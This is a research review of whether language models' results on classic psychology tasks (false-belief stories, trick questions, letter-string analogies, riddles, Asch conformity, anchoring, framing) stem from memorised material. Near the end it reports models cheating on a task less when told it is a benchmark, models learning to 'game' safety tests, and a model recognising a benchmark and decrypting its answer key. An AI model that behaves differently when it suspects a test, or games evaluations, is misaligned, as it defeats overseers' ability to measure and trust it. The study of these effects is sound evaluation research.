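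GPT-4's results fit a failure to make one inference better than they fit simple recall. It failed completely when it had to infer that the character could see the object. But in the study by Shapira and colleagues, it scored 83.3 per cent when someone told the character that the object had moved, and in one of Kosinski's controls, where Sam looks inside the bag, it answered correctly in 88.5 per cent of runs. If GPT-4 had just been repeating the original answer, it should have failed these versions too.

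Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this more directly by changing the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

Failure to infer what a character can see doesn't explain every error. When the question was about the person who had moved the object, GPT-4 scored 68.8 per cent, while text-davinci-002 had scored 93.8 per cent. Answering that question requires no knowledge of glass or boxes. A model that has learned to expect a character to be mistaken could easily get it wrong, even if it remembers no particular story.

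### Newer models and newer stories

Altered stories lose their value as unseen tests once they are public. Ullman warned that developers could train models on published variations, and apologised for probably "shooting future researchers in the foot". Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend using open models to avoid it. The items from Strachan and colleagues are now public too, so they can't serve as unseen stimuli for models trained since.

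For this reason, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new task for each of Ullman's eight changes. They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. The models had near-perfect scores on established theory-of-mind tests and made outright errors on only two of the eight changes, the transparent containers and the object placed on a container. GPT-4 had scored 0 on the same two changes in 2023.

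In these errors, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task", which suggests that recognising a familiar plot can still mislead a reasoning model even when the story is new. The missing inference about sight may also have contributed. De Haan and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new form of reasoning about minds. Because the tasks were new, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the successes, but one task per change is too few to estimate how often a model would fail.

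Results on older items are harder to interpret. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine existing theory-of-mind benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 70.9 per cent, slightly less than the 71.6 per cent of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. Models may still have improved over that period. The newer model may have scored lower partly because models had to reply with just an option label, which may have suited it less. Either model may also have seen some of these existing questions in training.

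Chung and colleagues also dropped 50 questions because their stories left out an event that the official answer depended on. Those questions might have been a useful test of contamination. Each had two options and no way to work out the answer, so a model that agreed with the official answers much more than half the time would probably have learned them, or guessed the missing event from the usual plot.

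In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside language models, mainly the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to find out how they solve the stories. They found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph rather than someone's belief, and in tasks without natural language.

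This makes it unlikely that the model relies only on memorised false-belief stories. It also means a right answer may come from a general ability to notice when information is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

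## Reasoning puzzles rebuilt from new material

Some of the reasoning puzzles psychologists use most are also among the most widely published. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick introduced in 2005, has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, but a model that gives it may have either solved the problem or reproduced the answer from its training data.

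### Two hundred new trick questions

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave language models 150 new problems, 50 modelled on each of the three originals. (Another version, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, has Michal Kosinski as third author.) Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the problems. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The tempting answer for the rice cooker is $160, and the right one is $80. The researchers added 50 semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.

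Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to 86.7 per cent of the 150 problems and the right answer to 5.3 per cent. Across all 200 questions, text-davinci-003 got 10.5 per cent right, ChatGPT 79.5 per cent and GPT-4 97 per cent.

The older model's errors on the price problems came from the "more than" phrase rather than an inability to subtract. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase, which leaves a simple subtraction, the model solved all of the problems.

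New wording and numbers prevent a model from reciting "5 cents", but each type of problem can still be solved by a fixed method. In the price problems, the answer is half of the total minus the difference: (200 − 40) / 2 = 80. If 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, 5 cleaners also take 2 hours to clean 5 rooms, so the answer is the number of hours given in the question. If a patch of moss doubles daily and covers a rock in 264 days, it covered half the rock the day before, so the answer is one less than the number of days given. A model could learn all three methods from published explanations of the original test.

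The study contains some evidence that models can pick up such recipes, since text-davinci-003's score rose to 77.5 per cent when 45 solved examples preceded each question. Hagendorff and Fabi still think it unlikely that OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on these particular tests, and suggest that general training in step-by-step reasoning explains the improvement. GPT-4's success on the semantic illusions supports this view a little, because those questions have no common recipe beyond distrusting the question. But the researchers deliberately left out the original problems, so they cannot estimate the effect of memory by comparing scores on old and new ones.

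Psychologists have the same problem with people. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) replaces the original questions because many participants may know them, and prints the new questions with their answers. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) also uses less familiar questions and lists the answers in an appendix. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) asks participants whether they have seen each question before and subtracts 0.167 points for each one they recognise. This correction is hard to apply to a model because its report of what it has seen may be wrong.

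### One problem in two alphabets

Letter-string analogies have led to a much longer argument about memory. The solver sees one string of letters change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. Burns and Holyoak (1994) discussed such problems and people's usual answers to them decades before anyone gave the problems to a language model.

A researcher can make the material unfamiliar by shuffling the alphabet and showing the solver the new order. One shuffled alphabet used in several studies begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the other 13 letters are also shuffled. The table shows the same problem in the usual and shuffled alphabets.

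| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the example | a b c d becomes a b c e | x y l k becomes x y l w |
| Find what changed | The last letter, d, became the next one, e | The last letter, k, became the next one, w |
| Read the new string | i j k l | t n j r |
| Find the letter after its last one | m follows l | q follows r |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

The answer "i j k e" also follows a rule, which is to replace the last letter with e. Researchers count the more abstract answer as correct because most people give it.

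In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave text-davinci-003 and 57 students six types of problem using the ordinary alphabet: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing a wrong letter, and sorting. The model outperformed the average student on most types. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged without specific training.

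Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody had shown the problems to be new to the model. They used the shuffled alphabet above and also required steps of two letters instead of one, so that "x y l k" became "x y l b". The same model got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six types. The other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, only require letters already in the string. The 121 students who took the test did about as well as on the ordinary problems. Hodel and West concluded that the model's earlier success came from its training data.

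They did check that the model could cope with the changes to the prompt, but the check was lenient. When they changed the prompt or shuffled the alphabet without enlarging the steps, the model kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on all but one type, and they considered this sufficient.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the alphabet less familiar in stages. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets at each stage, and also replaced letters with symbols. People's accuracy averaged 75 per cent across all versions and varied little between alphabets. GPT-3 averaged 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent, and all three did worse as the alphabets became stranger.

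They also used a stricter check, in which GPT-4 was given a shuffled alphabet and one of its letters. It named the next letter correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and the previous letter at least 93 per cent, so it could evidently apply "next" to the new order.

### Was it memory or counting?

Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without code, it solved 21.7 per cent of the shuffled problems. With code, which it used to look up positions, it did about as well as people. The version that could run code solved 22.5 per cent when told not to use it, so the improvement came from the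 code and not from another difference between the versions.

Hodel and West's problems had been online since August 2023, and the training data for this version of GPT-4 ran to December, so it could have included them. Webb and colleagues therefore also wrote problems in a second shuffled alphabet. According to the 2024 preprint of their reply, GPT-4 with code did almost as well on these as on the published problems, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published ones.

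The preprint's breakdown of errors covers only 120 problems. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 with one-letter steps and 30 of the 60 with two-letter steps. It failed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a two-letter step. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example, which supports the counting explanation. It also failed all 20 problems that required replacing a wrong letter, but 16 of those answers followed another valid rule.

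In a fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell rejected the idea that these problems require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that r is the twelfth letter to see that q comes after it. They added that letter-string problems were designed to avoid arithmetic.

The two sides' checks seem to conflict because they test different tasks. GPT-4 could almost always name a neighbouring letter, yet it identified the distance between two letters correctly only 10.8 per cent of the time. Solving an analogy requires finding the distance in the example and then applying it to a new letter, and Lewis and Mitchell's check covers only the second step. The 10.8 per cent is also strange, because random guessing among the five possible distances, from −2 to 2, would score 20 per cent, though the model may not have known the range.

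Both sides agreed that people should take the shuffled problems too, and that researchers should check separately whether the model understands the new order. Hodel and West added that human scores can show that the problems are reasonable, but not whether a model reasons. The two sides still disagreed about whether finding positions is part of the analogy, and whether a model that runs code shows the same ability as a person who doesn't.

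Using code also makes the test a weaker control for memory. The code turns an unfamiliar string into numbers such as 5 6 7 8, and continuing those is at least as familiar as continuing a b c d. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a fair point about reasoning, but the result can't show how well the model reasons with material that stays unfamiliar.

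### Measuring the extra demand

The dispute matters for any test with unfamiliar material. If a problem has two steps, the score is roughly

*P(correct) = P(finding the rule) × P(applying it to this material)*

where the second probability assumes that the model has found the rule. Suppose a model finds the rule 80 per cent of the time in either alphabet. In the ordinary alphabet, it always applies the rule correctly and scores 80 per cent. In the shuffled one, it applies the rule correctly half the time and scores 40. Its score has halved even though it never relied on remembered problems. A human comparison group doesn't correct for this if people find the extra step easy.

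So a researcher has to measure the extra step separately, as Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* They gave short letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. The problems used the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| Share correct | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
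|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did well with both alphabets and badly with the symbols, just as it had on the analogies, so trouble finding these neighbours may explain its drop on the analogies. Claude did about equally well with all three, so the same trouble can't explain why its analogy score fell by 22 points between the ordinary alphabet and the symbols.

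Memory of published problems remains one possible explanation. Another is that Claude could find a neighbour when asked for one, but not while also working out a rule. The models had to answer within ten tokens, so they couldn't reason in writing.

### The shuffled alphabet in 2026

The best models now solve these problems almost perfectly. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave each of five models 1,200 problems in the shuffled alphabet.

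| Share correct | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people Webb and colleagues tested had averaged 51.5 per cent on problems with two-letter steps, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. Reasoning effort also affected scores. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 per cent of the problems with one-letter steps.

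GPT-5.4's performance can differ only slightly between familiar and unfamiliar alphabets. The size of any difference is unknown for the other models, because Long and colleagues didn't test them on the ordinary alphabet. They also used only one shuffled alphabet, which had been public for three years. A new order would have been an easy precaution, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

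Some of the lower scores may reflect models following a different rule from the expected one. With two-letter steps, Qwen solved only 3 per cent of the problems that required replacing a wrong letter. Without those problems, its average would be about 75 per cent instead of 63. GPT-4 with code had mostly followed other valid rules on this type of problem, and Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer. They acknowledge that accuracy alone doesn't explain the errors.

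### Famous riddles without the trick

Memory can also lower a score, as it may have done when models gave the old answer to an altered false-belief story. Riddles show this more clearly because the original answers are well known. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday.

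They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave both versions to 100 people, who each answered six questions.

| Share correct | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on these, they answered as if the riddle still contained a trick.

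To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40 per cent of an original and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An easy topic would probably have raised both scores, so the opposite effects are good evidence that memorisation was involved. They don't show that the model recalled a specific answer, since the best-memorised riddles may also be the ones whose style most strongly suggests a trick.

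The difficulty adjustment applied earlier to the hinting and faux pas stories would overstate how much memory helps on the original riddles. It would give a memory effect of (84.9 − 50.7) − (50.5 − 80.5), or about 64 points, which combines the benefit of memory on the original riddles with its harm on the altered ones. The figure also includes the effect of people's preference for literal answers, which helps them only on the altered riddles.

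*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones, where they often repeated a memorised solution that no longer fitted.

Models from the first half of 2026 therefore still show the gap on riddles, at least without extended reasoning, which was off for all of the responses Fascendini and colleagues collected. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually recognised that the altered riddles had no trick. Extended reasoning might narrow the gap further, since the reasoning models de Haan and colleagues tested made few errors on altered false-belief stories.

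### Puzzles generated by rule

Writing 30 good riddles by hand takes time, and they stop being new once someone publishes them. A program can produce unlimited new puzzles, so no one has to keep a fixed set private. Webb and colleagues did this with digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. For example, the rows might be 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank. Each row contains the same three digits in a different order, so the missing digit is 5. Other rules keep the digits constant, increase or decrease them by a fixed step, or combine the digits of two cells in a third.

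Webb and colleagues argue that the models could not have seen these puzzles, because the researchers had invented the format. But all the puzzles had the blank in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell generated similar puzzles with the blank in a random position.

| Share correct | Blank at the end | Blank anywhere | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
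| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so the models didn't depend on familiar runs of numbers. Lewis and Mitchell left out the puzzles with increasing or decreasing digits because the symbols had no order. Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by 33 points. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it understood the format.

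Memory of published puzzles probably does not explain that drop, because the puzzles with the blank at the end were also new. A language model writes by continuing a text, so a blank at the end suits it. When the blank is in the first row, the model has to use digits that come after the gap. This may be another added demand, which most people hardly notice because they can look at the whole grid at once.

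A model can also learn a shared template during training. Ichien and colleagues (2023, *Cognitive Science*) discuss neural networks trained specifically on matrix puzzles. Two generated collections contain 1.42 million and 70,000 problems, and the networks succeed only when the test problems closely resemble their training problems. Even when every test problem is new, they can all come from the same few rules. A language model whose training data includes many solved letter-string problems could likewise learn the six published types and apply them in any alphabet.

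New items from an old generator rule out memory of particular answers, but not practice with the template. To test for such practice, a researcher would have to change the rules as well as the items. With letter strings, the researcher could add a type of transformation that no published set contains, and test both models and people on it in the ordinary alphabet and a newly shuffled one.

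## Classic experiments run with and without their name and textbook content

A model can recognize a famous experiment even when the test uses entirely new material, so memory of the old material and recognition of the experiment need separate tests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) varied the two independently in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models.

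### Two factors and four cells

Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s illustrates the design. Participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several other people in the room, who were secretly working with Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about 37 per cent of the time, although almost anyone gets the answer right alone.

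In Bose's version, five scripted participants write their answers in a shared transcript before the model answers. The prompt either tells the model that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or presents the same questions as a routine group task. The content is either the textbook line judgement or an invented equivalent, matching strings of symbols. The table shows which explanations predict that the model will follow the group.

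| | Textbook content | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment named | Memory, recognition, general tendency | Recognition, general tendency |
| Experiment not named | Memory, general tendency | General tendency |

Memory here means remembering answers or results attached to the original material, so it should produce an effect wherever that material appears. Recognition means the model identifies the experiment and produces the result it is famous for. Only a general tendency to follow groups predicts an effect in all four cells. The explanations overlap, since a model might recognise the textbook version without its name, and the name might help it recall the results.

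Bose crossed both factors with a persona. The prompt described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing, or gave no description. Bose ran each combination with 20 random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. He ran the conformity experiment on three open-weight models, but the other four experiments only on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona.

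| | People | Not named, textbook | Not named, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.010 |
| Framing effect | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
| Sunk-cost effect | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Refusals in the group experiment | – | 14.4% | 19.4% | 23.8% | 10.0% |

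### Conformity once the prompt names it

Without the experiment's name, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. With 120 scored trials per cell, its true rate of doing so was probably below about 3 per cent, so any general tendency to follow the group on this task is probably small. The textbook lines alone also had no effect, which rules out the simplest explanation based on memory.

When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3 per cent of trials with lines and 39.2 per cent with symbols. Memory of the lines can't explain the result with symbols. The 44-point difference could mean that familiar material strengthens the effect of the name, or that matching symbols is a different task. Bose used only one version of each task, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

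In its conforming answers, the model stated the right answer and then overrode it, in one case writing that it would follow the group although the correct line was 15 units long. That remark suggests that the prompt gave the lengths as numbers, which makes the task very easy for a language model. PsyPost describes a study in which models looked at images of lines. They were always right when answering alone, but began to choose the wrong line when the prompt indicated that a group had chosen it, especially if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges". So Bose's 0 per cent may not hold for other models or for lines shown as pictures.

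Naming the experiment had no visible effect on the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, unless the prompt also included the agreeable persona. The next table shows conformity when the prompt included both.

| | Textbook lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

Bose interprets the fall in conformity from 46.2 to 3.8 per cent as a sign that Llama 70B recalled the specific experiment. The persona sentence, which comes close to telling the model to agree with the group, can't explain the fall because it was the same for both kinds of content. Difficulty also seems an unlikely explanation. The Llama models got up to 10 per cent of the symbol questions wrong even without a group, but people usually rely on others more when a task is hard, so extra difficulty would be more likely to raise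 conformity than to lower it.

Memory is therefore a reasonable explanation for Llama 70B's results. The explanation would be stronger if the fall recurred with several invented tasks, since the model may treat numbers and symbols differently. Without the persona, the model followed the group in 0.4 per cent of the named trials with lines, so the 46.2 per cent does not show how it normally behaves.

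### When a name works as an instruction

The word "conformity" in the name "Asch conformity experiment" might act as an instruction, leading a model to conform even if its training data included nothing about Asch. Bose acknowledges this possibility and treats recognition of the experiment as only one interpretation of the results.

However, naming anchoring and sunk costs in the prompts made almost no difference to either result. Naming framing, which is also a well-known bias, had a large effect. This makes it harder to explain the difference by saying that "conformity" sounds like something to do, while "anchoring bias" sounds like a mistake to avoid.

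Two further prompts would help to separate the effect of the word "conformity" from recognition of the study. One could mention "the Asch line experiment", which identifies the study without using that word. The other could mention a "Varga conformity experiment", which doesn't exist. A model that follows the wording should conform more with the invented name, and a model that acts out a study it has read about should conform more with the real one.

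Bose proposed a wrong-name condition, such as presenting the conformity task as a study of anchoring, but did not run one. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's research on safety tests for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

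If psychological tests work similarly, a test's stated purpose may matter more than the model's knowledge that it is being tested. A small experiment on newer models fits this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57 to 53 per cent). The result doesn't contradict the one from OpenAI, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

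### Anchors for known and unknown quantities

In an anchoring experiment, people first consider a number, for instance by saying whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres. They then estimate its length, and their estimates tend to be higher after a high number than after a low one. The usual measure is

*anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)*

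If the anchors are 1,000 and 5,000 kilometres and the typical estimates are 2,000 and 3,960, the index is 1,960 / 4,000, or 0.49, the human figure Bose uses.

On real quantities, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned, so its anchoring index was exactly zero with every persona, with or without the experiment's name. On invented quantities, such as facts about made-up commodities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model's estimates were close to the anchor.

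It would be a mistake to conclude that new content revealed a bias that memory had hidden. When a quantity is invented, the anchor is the only number available, and Bose acknowledges that using it may be rational. A sensible way to combine an anchor with one's own estimate is

*estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate*

*w = s² / (s² + a²)*

where s is the uncertainty of one's own estimate and a is the uncertainty of the anchor as a guide to the truth. Under this rule, the anchoring index equals w. If the model knows the answer, s is zero and so is the index. If it knows nothing, s is very large and the index is close to 1. The same rule, with no bias in it, produces both of Bose's results.

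So the invented content changed the problem, much as a shuffled alphabet added a step to the letter-string analogies. The model resisted the anchors because it had learned the facts, not because it had memorized an anchoring experiment, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. A better comparison would use real quantities that the model can estimate only roughly. Its estimates without an anchor would show how uncertain it is, and an index well above what this uncertainty justifies would indicate a bias. Bose suggests questions with graded levels of knowledge but hasn't run them yet.

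### Framing on new content

In the textbook framing problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They tend to choose the certain outcome when the options are worded as lives saved, and the gamble when they are worded as deaths. The framing effect is the difference between the two wordings in the share of participants who choose the certain outcome.

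When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the certain option, however the problem was worded. When the prompt named it, the model chose that option in 99.4 per cent of trials when the problem was worded as lives saved but in only 37.5 per cent when it was worded as deaths, a difference of 61.9 percentage points. In an invented story about a logistics failure, the difference was 78.7 points.

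A model that had only memorised the textbook result should show a larger effect on the textbook problem, so Bose rules out that narrow form of memory. The model could still have learned the general lesson, that people avoid risk when a problem is about gains and accept it when it is about losses, and applied it to a new story. Invented content can't remove this second form of contamination.

The evidence that the effect grows on new content is weak, because there was only one story of each kind. If framing effects varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.15, two randomly chosen stories would typically differ by about 0.2, more than the 0.17 Bose observed. And with the agreeable persona, the effect was slightly smaller on the invented story (0.537 against 0.562).

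A model that almost always chooses the certain option might have a weak framing tendency that doesn't show. The skeptical persona allows a partial check, because with it, choices of the certain option fell to around 50 per cent when the prompt didn't name the experiment, and even a modest effect would be visible at that rate. The effect was 0.037 on the textbook problem and −0.144 on the invented one, so no human-like tendency emerged. When the prompt named the experiment, the same persona reversed the effect on both problems (−0.319 and −0.456).

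### No sunk costs, and many refusals

People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. To test for this effect, Bose compared responses to prompts with and without a sentence about earlier spending. The effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations of name, content and persona, and never exceeded 0.019 in either direction.

Bose suggests that models may lack the emotions behind the sunk-cost error in people, such as pride and anticipated regret, but adds that the experiment can't establish this. The prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, which makes the right answer easy. Textbooks that describe the error usually advise readers to ignore money already spent. A model that has learned this advice would show no effect, so memory can produce a null result as well as a human-like one.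 The table of predictions at the start of this section covers only memory that produces human-like results.

The fifth experiment tests whether people favour their own group when the groups are almost meaningless. In the textbook version, people are grouped by a supposed preference for Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, and each person divides points between members of the two groups. In the invented version, a coin flip assigns people to groups with nonsense names. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 10.0 to 23.8 per cent of trials, depending on the condition. With either persona, it refused in at most 4.4 per cent.

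Naming the study raised the refusal rate for the painting groups from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent and lowered it for the coin-flip groups from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent. Bose suggests that, for the coin-flip groups, the name made it clearer that the task was a harmless exercise. Each change is only a little over two standard errors, even if every trial is treated as independent, so the pattern should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

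Refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. In the named trials where the model did divide the points, favouritism averaged 0.215 to 0.248 for the painting groups, excluding the skeptical persona. Suppose the average for completed trials without a persona was 0.23. If the model would have split the points evenly in the 23.8 per cent of trials it refused, its favouritism over all trials would be about 0.18. If the refused trials would have been the most biased ones, the figure would be above 0.23. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes, so a less careful analysis could have missed them.

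Bose tried two more experiments and excluded them from the main results. One tested the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose used repeated runs of one model as the population, but these can't stand in for many people because they agree with one another far more than people do. If 95 of 100 runs prefer tea and each run estimates that 60 per cent of others do, the model seems to underestimate agreement by 35 points. The actual underestimates ranged from 3.8 to 18.5 points, and Bose attributes them to the design.

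### The trolley problem at an airport

An earlier study, *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), also moved a famous problem to new content, but did not vary the name separately. The paper presents software for giving psychological tests to language models and demonstrates it on the trolley problem with 15 models. In the first version, a trolley driver can turn onto a side track, killing one worker to save five, and the model says whether this is morally permissible. In the second, the model chooses whether to turn. In the third, an air traffic controller has cleared a light aircraft to land when a passenger plane carrying five people also needs the only runway. The controller can do nothing or revoke the light aircraft's permission to land.

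The table shows how often five of the models approved of intervening or chose to intervene, with about 250 answers per version.

| | Turning is permissible | Turns the trolley | Revokes the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

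Schelb and colleagues call the aircraft version equivalent and conclude that most of the models are inconsistent. But the question in the first version is different from the one in the other two. Someone can think turning the trolley is permissible and still decline to do it.

The second and third versions both require a choice, so they make a fairer comparison, but they differ morally. The controller would have to revoke the pilot's permission to land, whereas the trolley driver has promised the worker nothing. A person might reasonably turn the trolley but still let the light aircraft land. Without human answers to both versions, nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's 25-point drop is due to this difference.

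Memory of the trolley problem also explains the overall pattern poorly. Seven of the 15 models intervened more often in the aircraft version than in the trolley version, four intervened less often, and four always intervened in both. Memory could push different models in different directions, but this design can't show that it did. The results show that a model's answer to the famous dilemma doesn't reliably predict its answer to a similar one.

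The first version keeps a sentence from the philosophical literature in which "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for the worker to be on the side track, a joke about Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem. The second version drops her name. The two versions therefore differ both in the question and in whether the wording gives a clue to its origin, which would matter in a stricter test.

### New content doesn't hide the test

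A model might recognise the aircraft story as a version of the trolley problem. Test recognition means that a model identifies that it is being tested, or which test it is taking, whether or not it remembers the items. This can happen even with new items if they follow a familiar format, such as a statement about oneself with five answers from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Test recognition may explain the more socially desirable answers described earlier.

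Models now often infer that they are being tested without being told. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures from automated audits. In these audits, an investigator examines a model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts met that standard, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. A researcher running a psychological test would need that estimate.

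Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Two generations of a model may therefore score differently on the same questionnaire partly because the newer one recognises tests more often.

Some models can also identify a particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web searching and decrypted its answers. Search results can also contain leaked answers. A model with web access could look up a questionnaire's scoring key during the test, even if the key was not in its training data, so researchers should turn web access off.

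Recognition complicates every comparison between published and new items. Suppose that recognising a personality test raises a model's agreeableness score by 0.5 points, and that the model recognises the published version in 95 per cent of runs but the new one in only 60 per cent. Recognition alone then makes the published score higher by

*0.5 × (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.18 points*

even if the model remembers none of the items. A researcher who attributed the whole difference to memory would be wrong.

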